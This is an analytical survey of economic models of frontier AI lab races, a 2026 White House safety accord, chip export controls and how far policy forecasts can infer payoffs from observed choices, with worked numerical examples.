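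Problems arise when a lab suspects that its rival will never stop. If news takes two periods to arrive on average, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe when each lab sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, labs that are willing to stop may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, the model limits the chance that two willing labs both race forever. When each lab sees a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, that limit is 4%.

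Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces the loss from carrying on until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both labs wait, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8%, labs can agree to stop together if news takes longer than about 2.3 periods. If monitoring improves so that news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. Stopping becomes possible again only if news takes less than about 0.6 periods.

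A lab that never stops is a lab with a different objective. Forecasting such a race would therefore require knowing what each lab wants and what it believes the other wants. The result also depends on stopping being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if labs could restart, they might use the threat of doing so to support an earlier stop. Labs in their later model sustain pacing this way.

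They also consider a danger that persists after development stops, because the existing systems remain in use. Stopping then benefits labs only by keeping the hazard from growing. A hazard that is higher but rises just as steeply would prolong the race, because labs already in severe danger have less to protect.

### Whether the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, makes a bleaker claim. Tan argues that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy a dangerous system. Two players, which may be labs or states, can each be the first to deploy AGI of value V at a cost of I. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. The player that comes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

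- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys once the payoff from leading exceeds the payoff from following. Both payoffs include the expected loss (1 − π)D, so it cancels out, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The player therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), safety is a coin toss (π = 0.5), deployment costs 10 and the system is worth 60. If D is 100, leading pays −30 and following pays −50. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −480 and −500. Leading is better by 20 either way. With D at 100, deployment would be worthwhile in itself only if V were above 120, but the players deploy whenever V is above 20. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. (The formal statement of this last point has a sign reversed, but the claim is correct.)

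The algebra holds, but it compares only deploying now with having the rival deploy now. Both players could also wait. In Tan's model, safety research raises π over time, so waiting has value if the rival also waits, and that value depends heavily on D, the size of the catastrophe. If both players wait until π reaches 0.9 and then have an even chance of leading, each can expect 12 when D is 100, ignoring discounting, which is 42 better than deploying at once. When D is 1,000, each can expect −78, which is 402 better.

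D therefore cancels only for a player that is certain its rival will deploy immediately regardless of what the player does. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players choose whether to race at all. In that model, restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence relies on the same point. A state that refrains from a first strike may well avoid the war, so its payoff from holding back contains no expected loss to cancel the loss from striking, and a more destructive war deters it more.

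The cancellation also occurs in one case of Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, when a lab is level with a rival that always races. The hazard does not affect that lab's choice because the lab cannot change it. Elsewhere in the model, a higher hazard favours restraint. A forecaster who relies on the cancellation therefore implicitly assumes how the rival will behave, which is part of what the forecast was supposed to establish.

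If a player thinks itself safer than its rival, D affects its decision again, but now favors racing, because leading has an additional value of D times the difference in safety. Such a lab would race harder the more it feared catastrophe. In the example with D at 100, a player that puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4 would deploy at any positive value of V, whereas before it would have waited for V to reach 20.

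Tan's two remedies make the leader's payoff differ from the follower's. One is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Because the follower pays nothing, this cost does not cancel out. The deposit would have to be 2D to match what is best for both players together, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much if D is the loss from global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would need to receive about 45% of it.

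### What a month's delay must achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies a race among three labs. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A lab that devotes more to capability research finishes earlier but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard of catastrophe at every later level of capability by 64%.

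Each lab maximises

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for arriving later) × (B + Π × chance of winning).

B is what any lab is worth if all goes well, and Π is a prize for commercial leadership, which the baseline sets at three times B. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating it by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee a win.

Suppose a rule made all three labs finish a month later. The labs would lose 0.25% of their value through discounting, and nobody's chance of winning would change. Together they should accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard of the takeoff by at least 0.0025, which Gan calls the hurdle.

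A lab deciding alone has a much higher one. Delay costs it the same 0.25% in discounting plus 2.5% in reduced prospects of the prize, or 2.75% in all. And its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. It therefore holds back only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan divides this hurdle into:

- 0.25% for discounting
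- 0.50% for hazard that the lab does not count, because it falls on the other two labs
- 7.5% for the contest over the prize

In general the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)w. Here N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to a month's lead (0.075), and w the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). A common rule has a hurdle of just r. The labs keep adding research until the hazard that a further month would save reaches the hurdle, which leads to these outcomes:

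| | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs compete without a prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. Progress continues only because computing power doubles every six months, so by the end even 0.06% of it is a large amount. If the rule is allowed to delay the finish by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47%. The rule is also designed to maximise the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out everyone else's losses.

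Gan attributes most of the gap between 75% and 6% to the contest, but its share depends on the order of the calculation because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap if it is removed first and 39% if the uncounted hazard is removed first, for an average of 65%.

### Inputs that are judgments

The first row of the table consists mostly of inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example also supplies a fourth target, a 40% risk under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses that figure to set how productive safety research is. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and calibrates κ so that the model reproduces that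 share. The contest's 7.5% is what remains of the 8.3% after subtracting the other two parts. The fit determines only the product of κ and w, so the size of the prize can't be inferred from it.

Gan therefore repeats the exercise with a baseline risk of 25%. A common rule lowers this to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hurdle for racing labs is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, compared with 33 times before. The contest explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause.

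The calibration fails if the baseline risk is below about 12%, because discounting and uncounted hazard alone would then push labs past the 50% research share, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. He argues that the figure for this model should be higher because it applies to a full-speed takeoff, but a forecaster who used the survey figures unadjusted could not use the calibrated model.

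The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. If Gan keeps κ at its baseline value instead of refitting it, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff devote the maximum 95% to research. A 36-month takeoff changes the results less, and the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk to 4%. The outcome is far more sensitive to κ. Halving κ cuts the racing labs' research share to 8% and the risk to 49%, while doubling it raises the share to 95% and the risk to 81%.

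The productivity of safety research matters most in Gan's model. If safety knowledge did not grow over time, delay would only prolong the labs' exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan's case for a common rule therefore depends on his figure for this productivity, which he derived from another group's estimate of what regulation would achieve.

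The direction of some results is more robust. In every case Gan reports for the takeoff length and the baseline risk, racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow. In the baseline, the race also speeds up as labs are added. Two labs spend 11% on research, three spend 50%, and four spend the maximum. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fewer labs are safer, but they split a fixed total of computing power among the labs, while Gan gives each new lab its own. Gan also finds that labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately, since no lab could then get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. Real publication is late and incomplete, which restores some of the reward for speed.

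### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
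- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. It leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It does not cover how fast the companies may develop AI.

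Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race. In the model, a lab's research share affects its payoff through the hazard, its arrival date and its chance of winning. The accord sets no research share and does not penalize a high one. It also leaves the discount rate, the number of labs and the contest unchanged, so the hurdle is still 8.3% a month and the best choice is still 50%. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

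Audits might lead labs to spend more on safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk under racing would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they could then spend. Under a common rule, the same safety share would cut the risk to about 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

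The prediction follows from the assumed payoff and uses no evidence about the accord. The model would predict the same for any measure that neither limited nor penalized speed. The prediction would be wrong if the accord worked through something the payoff omits. For instance, a board committee might give weight to losses outside the company, which would change the lab's objective, or an auditor's findings might reach rivals and make a secret sprint harder. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the oversight works, and notes that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

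### Whether a promise to slow down can last

Auditors have a larger role in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. In the example with a hazard of 7% a year, suppose that labs learn of each other's progress after three years and that an auditor cuts this delay to one. Pacing then becomes possible, even though no rule limits speed. The accord as written might not shorten the delay, since it doesn't require anyone to share the auditor's findings. If it did shorten the delay, the race could slow in Fudenberg and Koh's model but still not in Gan's.

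The models differ even more sharply over an explicit promise to go slowly. Gan concludes that such a promise would not hold. Under his formulas, each of the three labs has a payoff of about 1.6 (with B as the unit) if all keep to the common rule, but a lab that goes back to a research share of 50% while the others keep their word gets about 2.2. A lab also achieves little by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's research share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

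But if all three labs race, each gets only about 0.5, less than a third of what it would have under the common rule. A lab would therefore have good reason to keep its promise if it expected its rivals to notice a breach quickly and race in response. The labs in Gan's model cannot respond this way because each picks one research share for the whole takeoff. Gan lists this restriction among the model's limits and leaves detection and response to a separate paper.

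Fudenberg and Koh let labs respond, which makes a voluntary promise viable when the hazard is high enough, though not necessarily likely to succeed. Where keeping and breaking the promise are both equilibria, it holds only if each lab expects the others to keep it.

If labs signed such a promise and broke it, a forecaster could not conclude that they cared too much about winning, because the same profit-seeking labs might have kept it with faster monitoring or more confidence in one another. Gan's forecast applies if labs cannot react to one another during an 18-month takeoff, and Fudenberg and Koh's applies if they can. To choose between the two forecasts, a forecaster would need to know how soon a lab learns that a rival has sped up and how quickly it could then change its own plans.

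## Trade models of export controls on AI chips

In most of the race models, a government only sets a rule that labs respond to. An export control is a rule that one government aims at another country, so forecasting its effects also requires an objective for each government. The main case is the American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Economists have long modelled governments that restrict trade for national gain, and in the 1980s they extended these models to industries in which a few large firms compete across borders. The models' predictions for chips depend largely on the objective assumed for each government.

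### Governments that want profit

The standard starting point is the model in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer 1984, published as a journal article in 1985). One firm at home and one abroad make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. The home government first announces a subsidy for each unit exported, and each firm then chooses its output, taking the other's as given. The government maximizes the home firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

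Suppose the profit on each unit, before any subsidy or tax, is 12 minus the total number of units the two firms sell. The model then gives:

| | Home output | Foreign output | Home gain | Foreign gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Home subsidy of 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both subsidise by 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Both tax exports by 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Home bans its own exports | 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 |

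The subsidy itself only moves money from the government to the firm, but it raises the country's gain by changing what the foreign firm expects. Without a subsidy, the home firm could not credibly threaten to produce 6 units, because its best output would be 4.5 if the foreign firm cut back to 3. A subsidy of 3 makes 6 its best output, so the foreign firm cuts back. But the foreign government has the same incentive to subsidise, and when both do, both countries are worse off than if neither had.

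Even with this objective, the advice depends on how the firms compete, as Brander and Spencer acknowledge. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed that if firms compete on price instead of quantity, the best policy can be an export tax. The advice also depends on the subsidy announcement being credible, which Brander and Spencer assume without explanation.

A ban is the worst policy in the table for the country that imposes it, so a forecaster who assumed that governments want only profit would have predicted that the United States would never stop its own firms from selling chips. To explain a ban, a modeller has to add a goal other than profit to the government's objective. The chip trade also differs from Brander and Spencer's model because the buyer is the rival itself, whereas in the model the buyer is a third country.

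### A price on the rival's capability

The simplest addition is a cost for the rival's military or AI capability. Suppose that the exporting country gains 10 from each unit of chips it sells. If it withholds a unit, the rival replaces a share d of it with chips made at home. Each unit of capability that the rival ends up with costs the exporter w. The exporter's payoffs per unit are:

- sell: 10 − w
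- ban: −wd

A ban benefits the exporter when w(1 − d) is greater than 10, which means that the capability the ban denies the rival matters more to the exporter than the lost sale.

| | Loss avoided by a ban | Gain from a sale | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 15, d = 0.2 | 12 | 10 | ban |
| w = 15, d = 0.4 | 9 | 10 | sell |
| w = 15, d = 0.2, government adds its levy | 12 | 12.5 | sell |

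At w = 15, the better choice changes when d passes one third, so two governments that fear the rival equally can choose opposite policies if they disagree about how fast its chip industry could grow.

The last row adds a levy of 2.5 on each sale, a quarter of the gain. (The White House announced a 25% charge on some chip sales to China in January 2026.) If the exporting firm pays the levy out of its profit, the country still gains only 10. A government that maximised the national gain would then keep the ban, but one that counted its own revenue as an extra gain would allow the sale. The levy would raise the national gain only if the buyer paid it through a higher price.

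The example assumes that a ban stops every sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American controls rely on officials being able to check who ends up with a chip, detect diversion through third countries and block access through foreign cloud services, but don't provide any of these abilities. Smuggling weakens a ban less than the rival's own chip production does, because the exporter's firms still get paid for smuggled chips. If 15% of the chips get through and the rival replaces another 20%, the ban avoids a loss of 9.75 and gives up 8.5 in sales, so the exporter still gains from it.

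The hardest number to find is w, because a rival's capability has no market price. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, handle this by assumption. Their dominant power, or hegemon, values its citizens' consumption minus δ times a smaller country's use of a technology that may come from a rival, so δ plays the same role as w. They call this "just a convenient reduced form representation", meaning that it stands in for motives they do not model. They also assume that δ is large enough for the hegemon always to want the smaller country to give up the technology.

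The next question is whether a hegemon should threaten foreign firms or their government. To block sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, for instance, the United States could press the Dutch manufacturer ASML or the Dutch government. Suppose a country has two industries. Without American supplies, the first would lose 5 and the second 2. Only the second uses the rival's technology, and it would lose 4 by giving that technology up. If the United States threatens only the second industry, its firms will refuse, because they would lose 4 by complying and only 2 by refusing. If it instead threatens the government with cutting off both industries, the country would lose 7 by refusing, so the government would rather make the second industry comply.

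Pressing firms instead of governments has an advantage when a technology becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that drops the technology makes it less attractive to the rest, and no single firm takes this into account. Clayton and colleagues find that the hegemon prefers to target firms when this effect is strong and governments when δ is high. A forecast of whom Washington will press therefore depends partly on δ, which the model takes as given.

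*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, models the chip dispute as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The United States moves first by choosing how strict to make its controls, on a continuous scale. The article concludes that the United States can force difficult trade-offs on China because of its lead in semiconductors. It infers America's objective from the restrictions, which it takes as a sign that national security now drives the contest beyond purely economic interests. This reading is plausible, but the same restrictions cannot then test the model, because any objective inferred from them would fit them.

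China can also retaliate. *Export Controls Game* (Yea, 2024) models countries that use export controls to balance security against economic interests, and cites China's restrictions on essential raw materials as a response to the American controls. In the ban-or-sell example with d = 0.2, a ban is worth 2 more than a sale, so retaliation that cost the exporter more than 2 per unit would make selling the better choice.

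### When the rival prepares for a ban

So far d has been fixed, but a ban gives the rival a reason to raise it. Trade theorists recognised early that policy affects investment. In a companion model, Spencer and Brander's *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, governments move first, and firms then compete through research as well as output.

*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) uses a simple model in which a firm's cost-cutting research is proportional to its output, because a cheaper process saves money on every unit. A subsidy to one firm therefore raises its output and research and lowers its competitor's. By the same logic, a ban on chip exports to a rival country removes foreign competitors from that country's market, so its own chipmakers sell more and have more reason to invest in research.

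A control can also bring in new producers. In Park's *A Model of the Chip War* (2021), a sanction on a choke point in the supply chain encourages less productive firms to enter the market. The sanction then helps foreign firms and harms domestic ones unless almost all firms, including the new ones, cooperate. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, provides some evidence that targeted firms respond. It found that Chinese firms increased their research spending after a 2007 American control.

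This response can make a partial control better than either a ban or free trade. Suppose the exporter withholds a share S of its chips and the rival replaces a fraction S/2 of the withheld chips. If w is 15, a total ban leaves the exporter 2.5 per unit worse off than free sale, because the rival replaces half of the chips. Withholding a third leaves the exporter about 0.8 better off than free sale, because the rival replaces only a sixth of the withheld chips. A model that allowed only a ban or free sale would predict free sale.

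The rival's expectations matter as well as its capacity. Suppose that it must build its factories before it knows whether a ban will come. Being able to replace a share d of the chips costs it 20d², and is worth 16d if there is a ban and nothing otherwise. If the rival thinks a ban has probability q, it maximises

16qd − 20d², which gives d = 0.4q.

When the rival sees an even chance of a ban, d is 0.2. An analyst who measured d at that point would recommend a ban, since w(1 − d) is 12. But if the exporter then announced a permanent ban and the rival had time to build, d would rise to 0.4 and the ban would no longer be worthwhile. Lucas warned of this kind of error. The value of 0.2 reflected the rival's response to the old policy, so it changes when the policy does.

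Neither policy is stable in this version of the example. If the rival is sure of a ban, it builds enough capacity that the exporter does better by selling. If the rival is sure of supply, it builds nothing, and the exporter does better with a ban. In the only equilibrium, the exporter bans with probability 5/6 and the rival builds enough to replace one third, which leaves the exporter indifferent between the two policies. The exporter may therefore ban chips one year and sell them the next, even if its objective never changes.

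*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies restricted AI models rather than chips. An adversary chooses how much effort to put into finding a substitute by weighing the value of earlier access against the cost of finding one, and this effort determines the rate λ at which it succeeds. Its chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). If replacing imported chips took ten years on average, this chance would pass one third after about four years. If d followed the same path, a ban with w at 15 would stop being worthwhile at that point. Commey holds the rates fixed when comparing policies, so the comparison leaves out any extra effort that a stricter policy might provoke.

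### Power through dependence

Targets prepare in advance in another model, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger. The game has three stages:

- Every government sets policy for its own firms, such as subsidies for home-made alternatives.
- The hegemon makes demands on foreign firms and threatens to cut off any firm that refuses.
- The firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

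Each government's stated objective is its own consumers' welfare. In the basic version, this means the hegemon maximises the payments it can extract, and the other governments maximise the profits their firms have left.

The paper applies the basic model to financial services, which work better when more firms use them. Suppose a foreign bank would earn 10 with access to the American payment system. If it lost access while other banks kept using that system, it would earn only 6 on its country's own underdeveloped alternative. The hegemon can therefore demand 4, leaving the bank with 6. If the bank's government blocks the American system in advance, all the country's banks use the local one, which then works better, and the bank might earn 7. The government therefore blocks the American system, and 3 of the original 10 is lost.

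In the basic model, every country cuts itself off completely. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome extreme, and their general version predicts only a tendency toward it. They also find that a hegemon can gain by binding itself to coerce less, because other countries then have less reason to prepare. The same is true of the exporter in the ban-or-sell example. Its equilibrium payoff is −5 per unit, but if it could bind itself to a 50% chance of a ban, the rival would replace only 0.2 and the exporter would average −4. Once the rival had built so little, however, the exporter would be tempted to ban for certain, so the promise needs outside enforcement.

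Unlike an exporter that fears its rival's capability, this hegemon encourages other countries to use more of its supplies, because it gains power when they depend on it and it can threaten to cut them off. If Washington wanted this kind of power over China, it would sell chips and try to keep Chinese alternatives weak, but it might refuse to sell at all if it wanted China to have less AI capability. A forecaster who knows only that the United States puts "national security" first cannot tell which policy to expect.

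Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon's power rises disproportionately as it approaches full control of an input, so it can lose a lot of leverage when its market share falls from 95% to 85%. A rival might therefore escape much of the pressure by building a fairly small industry. This would help less if the rival's problem was a shortage of chips rather than exposure to threats, because it would still lack most of its supply.

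### The cost of full decoupling

*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China. This is the best-known dollar figure in the debate over export controls, and it comes from a simulation that does not model strategic choices. Long wrote the report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that had already opposed broad controls. Six months earlier, ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepted a ban on sales to the Chinese military but called exclusion from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

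The $77 billion is American firms' existing revenue from China, which bought $151.3 billion worth of semiconductors in 2024, 50.7% of them from American firms. The simulation assumes that a full break would eliminate all of this revenue and that milder scenarios would eliminate 50%, 25% or 10% of it. Long assumes that research spending stays at 17.7% of revenue, so a full break would reduce it by about $14 billion. The estimate of more than 80,000 lost industry jobs comes from dividing the lost revenue by revenue per employee.

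These figures measure the revenue that would be lost if the whole trade ended. They cover all semiconductors, including memory chips and sensors, and Long notes that the actual controls are much narrower. The lost revenue is larger than the net loss to the American economy, since some of the workers and money would go to other uses.

Long concludes that policymakers should keep controls "to a minimum", which requires weighing these costs against what the controls achieve. The simulation cannot support that comparison, because it assumes that other suppliers replace every lost American sale. It removes the United States from each product market and scales up the other countries' shares to total 100%. South Korean firms gain about $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion, with $5 billion going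 to the rest. China therefore gets as many chips as before. In the ban-or-sell example, the exporter would lose 10 and avoid no loss, so a ban could never be worthwhile, however large w was.

Long makes this assumption explicit by supposing that the United States does not use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. The report also says that foreign firms would need significant time to catch up with American designs. If so, China would go without some advanced chips in the meantime, which is the aim of the controls.

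The simulation also leaves out any extra Chinese investment. Long expects Chinese firms to put their new revenue into research and innovate faster, but in the simulation their share of the lost American sales is about 12% both in the first year and ten years later. If a break with China sped up the Chinese chip industry, the simulation would understate the long-run cost to American firms.

### One state, several objectives

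The game models assign each government a single objective. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that American policy has swung between strict and lax because the government depends on the firms it restricts. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and controls on sales to the Soviet Union and China were stable. By 2024 its share had fallen to 19%. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, so these firms had strong reasons to lobby against controls.

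Bloomfield and Gordon make this argument in words, but the ban-or-sell example can express it. Suppose lobbying makes the government value each unit of its firms' profit at 1.25. A sale is then worth 12.5 to the government, and at w = 15 and d = 0.2 it sells. The levy led to the same choice, so the choice alone would not show whether the government wanted revenue or had given in to pressure.

The difference matters for Bloomfield and Gordon's proposal to pair strict controls with tax credits for the affected firms. The credits would move money from taxpayers to firms without changing the national total. If the credits ended the lobbying, the government would again compare 12 with 10 and keep the ban. If the government was selling chips because it wanted the levy, the credits would only add to its costs.

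Bloomfield and Gordon also answer the objection that chip factories are already at full capacity, so firms could sell the withheld chips elsewhere. If selling to other buyers would yield a gain of 8 per unit, the exporter would lose only 2 from a ban and should impose one whenever w(1 − d) is greater than 2. They accept that lost sales may not reduce output in the short run, but they argue that firms plan research around the size of their future market, so the controls would still weaken the industry that gives the United States its lead.

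*GPS-Bench* (2026) has language models play 13 actors involved in the 2022 controls, including the US and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and ASML, and gives each a documented record, objectives and red lines. The actors divide by interest rather than nationality. The American political actors want to expand the controls, while chipmakers and labs from both countries want to adjust them. China's government prefers to keep the controls because they support its push for self-reliance.

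These positions are little evidence of the real actors' objectives, because the researchers supplied the objectives. The simulated actors also rarely changed their minds. Over ten rounds of persuasion, positions shifted in 1 of 370 moves with one language model and 13 of 390 with another. The real American government was easier to move. Bloomfield and Gordon report that the president reversed course on chip controls after months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive. A forecaster who knew what each side wanted could still have missed the reversal without knowing how much weight the president would give each side.

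## What observed choices can reveal about goals

Forecasters who do not know how a lab or a government weighs its aims can try to infer the weights from its past choices. The calibration in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows how this can fail even in a simple model. The speed that Gan assumes for racing labs fixes only the product of κ, the contest's sensitivity to a month's lead, and w, the prize's share of the industry's total value, at 0.0375 a month. Gan sets w at 0.5, which makes κ 0.075, but a smaller prize that depends more on speed, with w at 0.25 and κ at 0.15, fits the assumed speed equally well.

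Now suppose a government taxes away half the prize. If the prize is Π and each lab keeps B whoever wins, w is Π/(Π + 3B). Halving Π therefore cuts w from 0.5 to 0.33 in Gan's version, and from 0.25 to 0.14 in the version with the smaller prize. The hurdle, which is the monthly cut in hazard that would persuade racing labs to accept more delay, then differs between the two:

| | w = 0.5, κ = 0.075 | w = 0.25, κ = 0.15 |
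|---|---|---|
| Hurdle today | 8.25% | 8.25% |
| Hurdle if a tax halves the prize | 5.75% | 5.04% |
| Hurdle if a lead matters half as much | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The table applies the paper's formula to cases that Gan does not work out. The research shares that Gan reports for other hurdles suggest that, under the tax, labs would spend roughly 15% of their computing power on capability research in one version and 11% in the other. A forecaster cannot determine from the racing record which share to expect.

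The last row is more encouraging because both versions would give the same hurdle if a policy halved κ, for instance by making it easier for customers to switch to a later model. They would agree because the policy halves the one quantity that the record determines.

### Payoffs that leave no trace

Economists have studied this problem closely in dynamic discrete choice models, where an agent repeatedly picks from a short list of actions and considers how each would affect its later position. Suppose a lab can be in any of three market situations, and in each it either releases a model or holds it back. The economist wants to know six payoffs but can observe only three independent frequencies, which are how often the lab releases in each situation. With A actions and X situations, there are AX payoffs and (A − 1)X independent frequencies, so the economist needs X further restrictions from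 another source.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) traces this result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). It holds even if the economist knows how heavily the agent discounts the future, which economists rarely do. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), Rust also showed that choices alone do not identify the discount factor. For example, a lab that rushes out a model may care little about the future, or it may care a lot but gain even more from being early.

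Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, work out what this means for firms that enter and leave a market. Such a firm pays an entry cost to set up and a fixed cost in every year it operates, and it collects a resale value if it leaves. The record of entry and exit cannot separate the three. Take a lab for which money is worth 5% less if it arrives a year later, and compare its actual costs with two sets that an economist might wrongly assign to it:

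| | Entry cost | Yearly cost | Resale value | Net cost of entering for one year | Net cost of staying one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Resale value assumed to be zero | 4 | 1.3 | 0 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Yearly cost assumed to be zero | 30 | 0 | 26 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

At its actual costs, a lab that enters for one year pays 11 and sells its equipment a year later for 6, which is worth 5.7 today, so the year costs it 5.3. Staying another year costs 1, plus the 0.3 it loses by delaying the sale of its equipment. These net costs are the same in every row, so at any given level of revenue, the lab would make the same choices in every row.

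The rows differ by something like a refundable deposit. Setting the yearly cost to zero lowers it by 1 and adds 20 to both the entry cost and the resale value, as if the lab had paid a deposit of 20 on entering, earned 5% a year on it, and got it back on leaving. A deposit on those terms costs the lab nothing, so it never affects what the lab does, and no one could detect it from a record of entry and exit, however long. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) gives the general form. An agent's choices stay the same if we assign any number to each situation and add to every payoff the number for the current situation minus the discounted number expected for the next one.

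Economists usually fill the gap by setting one of the three costs to zero, most often the resale value. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that this doesn't affect some forecasts but greatly affects others, although economists call it a normalisation, which suggests that it makes no difference.

### Forecasts that need less than the full payoffs

If every set of payoffs that fits the record leads to the same response to a policy, a forecaster can predict the response without knowing which set is right. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when this happens. The main cases, with examples for labs, are:

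| Change | Example | Does the record settle the response? |
|---|---|---|
| A known sum added to or taken from a payoff | A licence fee of 0.5 a year | Yes |
| An option removed | A ban on new labs | Yes |
| A new option that is a mixture of old ones | A lottery that admits half of the labs that apply to enter | Yes |
| A percentage change in a cost | A subsidy for 25% of the entry cost | Generally not |
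| A change in how conditions develop | A policy that lowers the expected future price of chips | Generally not |
| One group given another's payoffs | A new lab given an established lab's costs | Generally not |

The imaginary deposit explains most of this pattern. A licence fee raises the cost of staying from 1.3 to 1.8 in all three versions of the lab, and the deposit remains fully refundable. After a ban on new labs, existing labs still compare their revenue with a staying cost of 1.3.

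But a 25% subsidy would also pay a quarter of the deposit, and the lab would still get the whole deposit back on leaving. The subsidy is therefore worth 2.5 to a lab with the actual costs, 1 if the resale value is set to zero, and 7.5 if the yearly cost is set to zero. With the yearly cost at zero, the subsidy would cut the entry cost to 22.5, below the resale value of 26, so the model would predict that labs enter just to collect the subsidy and leave. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found this distortion in a simulated market. Setting fixed costs to zero inflated the estimated entry costs and resale values, and the model then greatly overstated how many firms would enter and leave under a percentage subsidy.

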